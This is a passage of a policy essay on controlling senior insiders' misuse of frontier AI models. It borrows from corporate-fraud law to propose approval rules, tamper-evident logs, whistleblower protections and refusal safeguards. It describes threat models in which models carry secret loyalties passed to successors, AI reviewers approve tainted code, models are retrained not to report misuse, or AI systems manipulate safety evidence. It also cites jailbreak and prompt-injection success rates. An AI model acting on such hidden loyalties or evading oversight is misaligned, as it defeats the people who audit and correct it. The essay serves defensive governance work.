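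Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and abandoned plans, shows two places where approvals could be stronger. In February 2026 the company listed a possible trial in which staff would use models only through a controlled interface and never handle the raw weights, but it did not choose this as one of the two projects to begin by April. Anthropic also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with its published rules of behaviour, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing the check routinely. Stopping is reasonable if the aim is to catch mistakes, but less so if the worry is a senior insider who can get around the ordinary reviews. Financial auditors always test some journal entries because of that same risk.

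An approval rule also has no effect on access routes that nobody has connected to it. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists another, in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources worked without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same problems. An auditor who looked only at approved requests would have missed both, so the test has to start from the routes people actually used.

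### When the chief executive asks for a guardrail-free model

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer asks for two weeks of private access to a model without guardrails. He wants help with a merger, says the talks are confidential, and complains that the ordinary model keeps refusing.

He has no login of his own, so he has to file a request naming the model, the purpose and how long he needs access. He can't choose who decides, because the system sends the request to a security officer and to a key-holder outside the company, whose consent the software needs before granting access.

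The approvers can address each of his points separately. His concern about confidentiality is fair, and they can meet it by limiting who may read the record of his conversations. They can also ask for examples of what the ordinary model refused. If those refusals were wrong, the company should correct the model for everyone. Otherwise, a merger is no reason to remove them. Neither approver has the authority to allow unrecorded use.

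The approvers would probably refuse. The main legitimate use of a guardrail-free model is research, such as measuring what a model could do in the wrong hands, and merger advice doesn't need such a model. After a refusal, he can appeal to the supervisor, but he can't send the same request to a more agreeable pair of approvers. If the approvers did find a task that needed the model, they could let a researcher run it, with full logging and access that ends the same day.

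The hypothetical matrix shows how a developer might handle this request and others on the list. "Supervisor" means whichever public or industry body oversees developers.

| Request | Approvers | Evidence | Escalation | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher wants a guardrail-free model | Safety lead and security officer, from different departments | Purpose, expiry date, why an ordinary model won't do | Board safety committee | Whether every session on the servers has an approval |
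| Senior executive wants the same | Security officer and outside key-holder | As above, plus a full record of use | Supervisor | Every such request, instead of a sample |
| Copy or move weights | Security officer and infrastructure lead | Destination, fingerprints, deletion date | Board safety committee | Whether a dummy model can leave with one approval |
| Change training code or data | Reviewers from two teams | Signed change and reviewers' comments | Head of internal audit | A sample taken directly from the system |
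| Change the rules of model behaviour | The team that owns the rules and a board committee | Old text, new text, reasons | Supervisor | Whether the approved text matches the text used in training |
| Switch off a log | Security officer and outside key-holder | Reason, time limit, substitute record | Supervisor, immediately | Whether each gap in the log has an approval |
| Change the list of approvers | Board committee and outside key-holder | Names, reporting lines, reasons | Supervisor | Whether the software uses the approved list |

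The hypothetical manufacturer's auditor needed to test only 25 approvals of new suppliers. Here the auditor should read every request from a senior executive, because there would be few of them and a single improper one could matter more than hundreds of proper ones.

### Why independence matters more than headcount

The security officer in this example works for the chief executive, who can end her career. Adding more people in the same position would do little, as a simple calculation illustrates.

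Suppose each approver has a probability *p* of wrongly consenting to an improper request through carelessness or poor judgment, independently of the others. Suppose also that there is a probability *c* that pressure from above makes all of them consent. The request then gets through in either of two ways. The pressure works, with probability *c*, or it doesn't and all *n* approvers make the same mistake anyway. The total is

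*c + (1 − c)pⁿ*

The table uses invented values, *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2. The last two rows add someone whom the chief executive can't pressure and whose mistakes are independent of the others'.

| Who must approve | Chance that an improper request gets through |
|---|---|
| One employee | 0.28 |
| Two employees | 0.208 |
| Three employees | 0.2008 |
| Two employees and an outsider who errs 10 percent of the time | 0.0208 |
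| Two employees and an outsider who errs half the time | 0.104 |

A third employee reduces the risk by less than one percentage point, and no number of employees can bring it below 0.2. An outsider reduces it by nine-tenths, and even one who is no better than a coin toss halves it, which is far more than any number of extra employees could achieve. The true values are unknown, but *c* is unlikely to be small at a company whose staff fear for their jobs, as many did at WorldCom.

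The calculation also shows why the requester must not choose the approvers. Suppose nobody is under pressure and any two of ten qualified employees may approve a request. If the requester can ask all ten, the chance of finding two who wrongly consent is about 26 percent. If the system assigns two approvers instead, the chance that both wrongly consent is 1 percent.

Adding approvers also increases delays and mistaken refusals. If each approver mistakenly rejects 5 percent of legitimate requests, two approvers block about 10 percent and three block about 14 percent. The small gain in security from a third approver therefore doesn't seem to justify the extra delays and refusals for researchers.

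The calculation relies on a weak assumption, that the outsider's errors are independent of the other approver's. If both rely on the chief executive's description, a good lie will deceive them both. The outsider needs information directly from the company's systems, such as what the model is and where the copy will go, and enough technical knowledge to understand it.

### Who could be outside the chief executive's reach

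A committee of independent directors is the most familiar candidate for approving sensitive actions. Davidson and colleagues recommend strong, independent boards. Such a committee would know the company and could handle confidential information. However, directors meet too rarely to decide on daily requests, and a founder who controls the shareholder vote can replace them.

Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. According to TNW, the trust can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not asked for one. The power is new, so this is weak evidence about whether the trustees would use it in a crisis. Still, it suggests that sensitive actions should require approval before they go ahead, because a body that can choose whether to intervene can easily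 do nothing.

A company could encrypt its stored model weights so that another organization, holding part of the key, would have to help unlock them each time. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain name system, has a similar arrangement. It can use the system's master signing key only when at least three of seven volunteers from outside the organization help to unlock it. An AI developer would need access much more often than ICANN does, so the key-holder would need staff on call. Encryption also protects weights best in storage. Once a model is running, the company's own engineers control the servers, and the key-holder can't control everything they do.

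The key-holder's independence depends on who can dismiss it, so the supervisor should appoint it and pay it from a levy, as with auditors. The key-holder should not also be the company's auditor, because it would then be checking its own decisions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from performing management functions for the companies they audit, and an AI law should copy that rule. The rule could also limit the role of the embedded outside evaluators Anthropic has committed to hosting. They would be well placed to approve requests, but if they did, they could hardly judge the approval system impartially.

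A regulator has more authority than either a committee or a key-holder. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare ways to enforce security at AI developers, drawing on industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. In their strictest model, a new government institute would run audits, inspections and its own simulated break-ins, and could suspend a company's operations. They rate this model highest for security and compliance but expect it to burden the industry most. The paper covers security in general, but all of these powers would help a regulator check an approval system.

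Having government officials approve individual requests would be less wise. It would be slow, and an official with a key could pressure a company or cooperate with its chief executive. The danger is smaller if outsiders can block actions but not start them. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest contracts that let both the company and the government veto particularly dangerous projects. The best arrangement is probably an outside key-holder for the few requests that come from senior executives or affect the safeguards themselves, with a regulator that inspects the system and hears appeals. Approval by two employees from different departments is enough for the rest.

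### Emergencies

Any approval rule needs an exception for emergencies, and the exception can easily become the normal route. Applying the rule only to actions that loosen a safeguard avoids most of this problem. One person should be able to stop a copy from being made, cut off a colleague's access or shut down a model at any hour without approval.

A few emergencies require looser approval rules. During an attack on the company's servers, an engineer might have to move weights to a clean machine at night, or the security team might need a model that doesn't refuse questions about malicious code. Having more approvers on call than the rule requires would help, as long as the system still assigns them. If no second approver answers, the system could grant access on one approval for a few hours, alert the outside key-holder at once, and require a written review the next day. The log should stay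 on throughout, since it is hard to think of an emergency that would justify switching it off. Because everyone concerned would know about the exception, it would be closer to what COSO calls management intervention than to override.

The details of such an exception matter. Under a goal in force until October 2026, Anthropic planned to audit certain new internal models for hidden or harmful tendencies. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete, and Anthropic said the officer "usually will". The company then had to finish the audit and seek another approval within "a reasonable period of time". It also promised to examine these decisions in its published risk reports, which is a real check. But a rule with a single approver, an open-ended deadline and an expectation of approval would be a poor one for emergency use of a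 guardrail-free model. A statute should set the deadline in hours and require the auditor to report how often the company used the exception.

### Approval by AI systems

Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so human reviewers may not be able to keep up for much longer. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. An AI reviewer has some advantages over the accountants at WorldCom, since it can read every change, doesn't get tired, and doesn't need a salary or visa that a chief executive could threaten.

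The main objection is that AI reviewers may not be independent of one another or of the company's leaders. Ten copies of a model have the same weights, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the others, and requiring all ten to agree is closer to having one approver than ten. In the formula, *c* would then represent a shared flaw instead of shared fear. Whoever controls the model's training could also create such a flaw deliberately. A model with a secret loyalty might approve code that passes the loyalty on to its successor. Anthropic similarly warns that once AI does much of the research behind safety assessments, people must consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

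A rival developer's model would make the reviewers more independent, but few companies would want it to read their training code. For now it seems safer to let AI systems refuse a request or refer it to a human, but not to count their consent toward the required number of approvals. An AI reviewer with a hidden flaw could then cause delays or miss a problem, but it could not replace a required human approval.

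## Logs, record-keeping duties and whistleblowers

Approvers can judge only the requests they receive, so an auditor needs a record of what the company's systems did to detect unapproved use of a model, and often an employee who will say where to look. The law has required companies to keep accurate accounting records since 1977, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added heavy penalties for destroying records and protection for employees who report fraud.

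### The duty to keep true records

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 after investigators found that US companies had been hiding bribes to foreign officials in their accounts. The act bans such bribes and requires public companies to keep records that fairly reflect, "in reasonable detail", their transactions and what happens to their assets. Companies must also have accounting controls, but SEC Actions' *The FCPA* points out that the law doesn't prescribe a particular system.

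The most important rule for executives is the ban on getting around the controls. Under the text published by the Department of Justice, nobody, including the chief executive, may "knowingly circumvent or knowingly fail to implement" them, or knowingly falsify the records. According to the law firm Willkie, the SEC can bring a civil case over false records without proving intent, while a criminal case requires knowing and willful conduct. An AI safeguards law could use the same two levels, with a fine for a careless gap in a log and prison for an executive who deliberately creates one.

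The controls required by the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 are meant to ensure that staff act with management's authorization, so a chief executive who authorizes his own access to an AI model has arguably complied. An AI law would have to require someone else to approve that access.

The record-keeping duty also probably covers too little. The law firm Mayer Brown (2017) argues that it applies only to accounting records, not to every record a company uses to run its business. In 2024, a federal court took a similar view of the rule on controls, rejecting the SEC's claim that the software company SolarWinds had violated that rule through poor cybersecurity. Existing law probably doesn't require an AI developer to log who opens a model's weights, even though the weights may be its most valuable asset.

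### Arthur Andersen and the destruction of documents

As Enron's troubles became public in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, told employees to follow the firm's document retention policy, which required them to destroy many of their Enron papers. Andersen knew that the SEC would soon investigate and would want those papers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*.

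A jury convicted Andersen in 2002, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction three years later because the trial judge had not told jurors that they must find the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court found it "striking how little culpability the instructions required", according to eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005). The Court did not decide whether the shredding was proper. The reversal came too late to save the firm, which had lost its clients after the indictment. Greenhouse writes in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* that Andersen had shrunk from 28,000 US employees to a skeleton crew.

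Prosecutors had charged Andersen with persuading other people to destroy documents, because the law at the time had no general ban on shredding one's own papers before an investigation began. Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act closed this gap by making it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that is only expected. The section also requires auditors to keep their working papers for five years, which SEC rules extend to seven.

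The Supreme Court has since narrowed the Act's obstruction provisions. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), which concerned a fisherman accused of having undersized fish thrown overboard, the Court ruled that "tangible objects" in section 802 covers only objects used to record or preserve information. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a case about the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, it limited a provision in section 1102 to interference with records, objects or other things used in an official proceeding. Neither ruling would help an executive who wiped a server log much, since a log is plainly a record.

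Someone accused of destroying an AI log might have a better defense if no federal agency was responsible for the matter, because section 802 protects only federal investigations and other federal business. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The person could also turn the log off beforehand, leaving no record to destroy. An AI law therefore needs to require that the record be created.

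The law should also set a minimum period for keeping logs. Otherwise a developer could delete evidence under a routine deletion policy, as Andersen did. Seven years is a reasonable start. But a secret loyalty can pass from one model to the next, so the developer should also keep the logs of a model's development for as long as anyone uses a model descended from it.

### What an AI log should record

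Davidson and colleagues point out that the log of a single session often reveals little. Someone looking for flaws in software may want to repair or exploit them, and planning a lobbying campaign is legal. The reviewer therefore needs to see many sessions together and know the user's role and duties.

| What the log records | Invented entry | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| User and role | Chief executive, no research duties | Someone is using a model that their job gives them no reason to use |
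| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights | The model is missing from the company's official list |
| Request and response | A question about army command systems | Similar questions over several weeks |
| Approvals | Names of both approvers | An action that nobody approved |
| Changes to safeguards | Refusal filter off from 14:10 to 16:40 | A gap longer than the approved one |
| Computing power | 300 chip-hours | Far more work than the logged requests would need |

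Davidson and colleagues add that developers could log both activity on researchers' own computers and the reasoning that AI systems write out while helping to build new models. These records could help an investigator find out who planted a secret loyalty, and how.

### How a hash chain exposes alterations

An administrator who can edit a log can also remove his own name from it. A hash chain makes this visible. Each entry gets a short code, or hash, like the fingerprint of a model. A program calculates it from the new entry and the previous code together:

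*codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)*

Here *H* is the hash function. Each code depends on every earlier entry, so rewriting one entry changes all the codes from that point on. The table shows this with invented codes, which are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original code | Code after someone rewrites entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer opens model A | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| 2. Chief executive opens a guardrail-free model | c41e | 08b9 |
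| 3. Engineer closes model A | 2d95 | e670 |

If the administrator rewrites entry 2 but leaves the codes alone, anyone who recalculates them will find that they don't match. If he replaces the codes too, the log will look consistent again. But if someone outside the company received the original final code, 2d95, on the day, they can compare it with the new one, e670, and see that the log was changed.

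The outside copy is essential because management can rebuild any chain that it alone holds. Giving the outsider only the codes would keep the log's contents private, but if the company deleted the whole log, an investigator could prove the deletion but not find out what the log contained. Sending out a full encrypted copy every few minutes is safer. The auditor and the supervisor should be able to decrypt it together without the company's consent.

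A hash chain protects only recorded entries. It cannot show that an entry was false from the start, or that someone ran a model on a server with no logging. To find unlogged use, an auditor can compare the log with records from another source, such as the data center's electricity records or a cloud provider's bills.

### Who reads the log, and how soon

WorldCom's false entries stayed in its ledger for months because the people who saw them either had no power or did not ask questions. Even a perfect AI log would not help if nobody independent read it in time.

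How soon someone should review a log depends on the action it records. If copying a model's weights takes six hours and a reviewer reads the log at nine every morning, a copy started at ten is complete by four in the afternoon, 17 hours before anyone looks. The log should trigger an immediate alert for copying and for any change to the log itself. A weekly review is probably enough for patterns of use, which take longer to emerge. Davidson and colleagues caution that later review helps only when a person needs many harmful responses from a model. In a military system, one harmful response might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

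Software would have to read most of the logs, because a large developer's staff and AI agents generate far more entries than people could review. But the software's alerts must go to someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Internal audit could handle alerts about ordinary researchers, with a copy to the supervisor. Alerts about senior executives should go to the supervisor first, since the chief executive's own staff may tell him about any warning they receive.

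### Objections to keeping logs

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that logs create legal risk, since a court could order a company to hand them over as evidence. This gives a developer's lawyers a respectable reason to log as little as possible. Accounting rules usually address this problem by requiring every company to keep the records, so that none is at a disadvantage to its rivals. A legislature could also restrict how private parties use the logs. US law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can concentrate on the cause. A similar rule for AI logs would make some victims' claims harder to prove, so it should leave regulators and prosecutors free to use the logs.

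The privacy objection to full logs is serious. Employees may ask a model about their health or pay, and a full log would record those questions. Worse, the log could help an executive identify an employee who had been collecting evidence against them. A law should limit detailed logging to work on the company's models and exclude customers' conversations. It should let reviewers open the contents only after an alert, and require a record of each time they do. It should also bar executives from searching the log for the source of a complaint.

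Developers also worry about secrecy, because research logs contain valuable ideas and an outside copy is another target for thieves. Encryption reduces this risk, and the log never needs to include the model's weights. The remaining risk is probably smaller than the risk of leaving the only copy with the people whose work it records.

### Who exposes fraud

Someone reading logs has to know what to look for, and employees often already do. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with assets above $750 million. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud.

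| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for health care or energy | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Employees exposed more of the frauds than any other group, but still less than a fifth. Dyck and colleagues think access to information explains much of the pattern, because employees and industry regulators learn about a company through their normal work. Journalists mattered more in the largest cases, exposing 24 percent of the frauds when the researchers weighted cases by fines and settlements.

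The more recent *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips revealed 43 percent of the frauds, and 55 percent of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all cases. Internal audit found 15 percent and outside auditors only about 2 percent. The cases are mostly thefts, with a median loss of $104,000, and members chose which ones to submit, so the report is less informative than Dyck and colleagues' work about fraud at the top of large companies.

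Automated monitoring found only about 3 percent of ACFE's cases, but those frauds had typically lasted about seven months, compared with 12 for those revealed by a tip. Monitoring suits an AI developer better than an ordinary company, because almost everything of interest at an AI developer happens on a computer. Monitoring and tips work best together, since reviewers can use a tip to decide where to look in the logs and then use the logs to confirm it.

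### Complaint channels, protection and rewards

Section 301 requires a complaint channel to the audit committee, but most people don't naturally report to someone that senior. ACFE found that whistleblowers who approached someone in person, instead of using a hotline, most often told their direct supervisor (32 percent). At WorldCom, supervisors were often the ones asking for the false entries.

An employee who loses her job for reporting fraud can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, and can appeal to an administrative judge. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* examined every decision from the first three years and found that OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of 361 cases (3.6 percent) and judges did so in 6 of 93 appeals.

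Many complaints failed before anyone considered whether the company had retaliated. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline. Others worked for a contractor or a private subsidiary, or had reported fraud in general when the judge required a report of fraud against shareholders. When judges considered why the company had punished the employee, employees won 55.6 percent of the time. At OSHA the figure was 10.7 percent. Moberly attributes this partly to the agency's misuse of a burden of proof that Congress had written to favor employees.

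By May 2011, OSHA had found merit in only 21 whistleblower complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and dismissed 1,211, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). These counts leave out settlements, which probably include some of the strongest cases. Congress doubled the deadline for filing a complaint to 180 days in 2010. The Supreme Court extended protection to employees of a public company's contractors in 2014, and ruled in 2024 that employees need not prove the company meant to retaliate. These changes should have improved employees' chances, but we can't tell by how much from the old figures.

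Legal protection does not remove the other risks of reporting. In the study of who exposed fraud, 82 percent of the named employees said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that the Act had encouraged more employees to come forward. The share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 percent after the Act, while the share exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent. The study covered only a short period after the Act, so the fall in the employees' share may mean little.

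Financial rewards seem to work better. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Frivolous lawsuits were no more common in health care, which suggests that the rewards did not encourage false claims. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created similar rewards for people who report violations to the SEC, giving them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected in cases above $1 million. The SEC has paid out more than $2 billion.

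An AI law could not simply copy these percentages. Reporting a disabled safeguard in time may prevent a disaster without producing a penalty from which to pay the whistleblower, so the reward would have to be a fixed sum. It would also have to be large, because employees of leading AI companies may own stock worth millions of dollars.

### Whistleblower law for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use his case to explain why ordinary whistleblower laws help AI employees so little. Those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal.

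California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, partly fixes this. According to FindLaw's text of the law, employees responsible for critical safety incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If the developer punishes them, it must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same even without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. Any officer or director accused in a report is not sent it. This exception is sensible, but it would do little to keep a report from a founder who had chosen the other directors.

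SB 53 also might not protect against the threat from senior insiders. The law counts a danger as catastrophic only if it arises in certain ways and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that those ways exclude a cyberattack, murder or theft that a model commits on a human's orders. An engineer who discovers that the chief executive is giving the next model a secret loyalty may have no protection if the plan breaks no law and doesn't contradict the company's published safety framework.

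A law requiring the three safeguards would solve much of her problem without changing whistleblower law. Planting the loyalty would probably mean bypassing an approval or a log, which the law would prohibit, and California already protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. She would not have to estimate how many people might die in order to be protected. Contractors would still lack protection, although developers often hire them to test models for safety. The state's maximum fine for retaliation would remain $10,000, so a large developer would have more to fear from her lawsuit than from the fine.

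Whoever receives the engineer's report must be able to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says the attorney general's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert. One expert would be a start, but an office that can't read a training log will struggle to judge whether the engineer is right.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors and former employees, and protect reports about dangers to national security or public safety. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, also includes whistleblower protections. It would block state regulation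 of AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, so employees in California could lose some protections and gain others.

### When AI agents replace the witnesses

All these laws depend on an executive needing employees, some of whom will see what he is doing. Suppose 40 people work on a project and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting something seriously wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. If AI agents replace all but three of them, the chance falls to 14 percent. Real employees influence one another, and dozens at WorldCom kept quiet together, so the first figure is too optimistic. But the fall would still be large, and stronger legal protections would only affect the three people who remain.

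Davidson and colleagues suggest making AI systems alert independent people outside the project whenever someone asks for help with a coup. Like AI reviewers of code, these systems would be hard to intimidate, but reports from a thousand copies of one model may be worth little more than a report from one witness. An executive could also retrain the model not to report, which would silence it more thoroughly than firing silences a human whistleblower. Any change to how a model reports misuse should therefore need the same outside approval as switching off a log.

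AI systems would also raise false alarms, perhaps many. This is tolerable if each report only leads a person to check the log, just as a tip leads a fraud examiner to investigate. The human teams that Davidson and colleagues want to keep in charge of development could also serve as witnesses. A law could support this by requiring a minimum number of people to follow each major training run and read its logs, and by giving them protected jobs and a direct line to the supervisor.

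## Refusal safeguards and other automatic blocks

A witness can report an executive's misuse of a model only after it has begun. A refusal safeguard is meant to prevent the misuse by denying the executive the model's help. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers little guidance on such safeguards.

### Blocks, alarms and disclosures

| | When a company pays a supplier | When an executive uses an AI model |
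|---|---|---|
| Preventive block | The payment system rejects a bill with no matching delivery receipt | The model or a filter declines a prohibited request |
| Detective control | A reviewer finds the payment in the ledger | A reviewer finds the conversation in the log |
| Disclosure duty | Managers report that nobody was reviewing payments | The developer reports that its filter was off for a month |

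A preventive block doesn't depend on anyone's courage or attention at the moment of misuse. But it will sometimes stop legitimate work, and if it fails, nobody may notice unless a detective control is also in place. A disclosure duty is the least direct safeguard, since it helps only if investors, directors or regulators react to what they read.

Sections 302 and 404 of the Act mainly require disclosure, and no section requires accounting software to reject a false entry from the chief financial officer. The SEC's rules for stockbrokers contain a closer precedent for refusal safeguards.

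### The market access rule

Some brokers can send orders straight to a stock exchange by computer, and some let customers do so under the broker's name. In November 2010, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, to limit the damage such orders could do.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker needs controls reasonably designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit the broker has set in advance. The controls must also reject orders with an implausible price or size and orders that look like duplicates. The broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, so the rule combines a preventive block with a detective control.

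These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who wants to exceed a limit can't switch it off. The only exception lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but the first broker stays responsible for them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, this certification is based on periodic testing of the controls.

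This rule is much closer to a refusal safeguard than anything in Sarbanes-Oxley. The main difference is that it protects the market from a broker's customers and mistakes, while leaving the broker's chief executive in charge of the controls. For safeguards that constrain senior executives, an AI law would have to put the outside key-holder in charge instead.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software made billions of dollars of unintended trades. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

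Knight was updating its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg.

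Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to. When the market opened on August 1, orders carrying the reused setting reached the missed server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had filled the original ones.

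Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in unwanted short sales (sales of shares it did not own). These positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on them.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but they were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the account fill up on a monitoring screen, which showed trades only after they had happened and did not display the limits. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were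 working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

The SEC found that Knight had checks earlier in an order's path but not in the router, the last stop before the market. An AI developer could make the same mistake by putting a filter on its public chat product but not on the research server that executives use to reach the model. Power Peg resembles a model without guardrails that researchers left on a server after they finished using it.

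Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. By the SEC's account, Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011, which shows that a missing block can go unpunished for a long time when nothing has yet gone wrong.

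### What the chief executive's certificate was worth

Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012, less than five months earlier. Because of a drafting error he did not notice, it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. Eight senior employees had signed sub-certifications in a report with a similar error. The SEC found the certificate defective, but accepted that the chief executive and the eight employees believed Knight was in compliance.

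The right wording would have made the certificate false, because the work behind it was inadequate. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. When the chief executive signed, the written description of the controls was still missing key systems, and he knew that revisions were pending. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market. It fixed that system without checking whether others could send erroneous orders.

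Honest people can sign a worthless certification if nobody has looked for missing controls. Before an AI developer's chief executive certifies its refusal safeguards, testers should try to reach each model by every route, including routes nobody is supposed to use.

### What an auditor could attest about refusals

A refusal safeguard has to judge requests in ordinary language, which is much harder for a program than comparing every order with a numerical trading limit. An auditor could still give a firm opinion on where the safeguards are and who can change them, using the methods that apply to other software.

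That opinion would have to name a particular version and configuration, because developers can attach different safeguards to the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, explains that the two are one model in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the 5.2 versions follow the same arrangement. A company's instructions to the model also affect how it responds. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives safety instructions, than when programmers used it without any.

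How well a model refuses is a statistical question. If a model fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, to remind them that a complication they had not yet seen could still happen.

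| Tests with no failures | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. A developer could use AI to write 3 million test requests cheaply, but many would be variations on the same few ideas, so they would not be independent.

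Current models' safeguards sometimes fail. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of a system card from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84 percent of single requests that broke the rules. At that rate, about 21,600 in a million similar requests would get a harmful answer. Some models are much easier to manipulate than others. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* describes tests by the security company Gray Swan in which hostile instructions inserted into requests succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against one model and 94.3 percent against another.

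### Why real attempts differ from tests

The rule of three assumes that future requests resemble the tests. Someone trying to misuse a model chooses requests he expects to work, and can try again when they don't. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63 percent. If an alert cuts off his access after ten refusals, that chance falls to about 1 percent. Refusals are therefore much more valuable when someone outside the executive's control reads the log of refused requests.

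Further training can also make old results obsolete. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after finding them less resistant to attempts to bypass their refusals. Claude Mythos Preview scored 1.4 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6 for harmless responses. A newer model isn't necessarily better at refusing, so an auditor's opinion should lapse as soon as the developer retrains the model or changes its filters.

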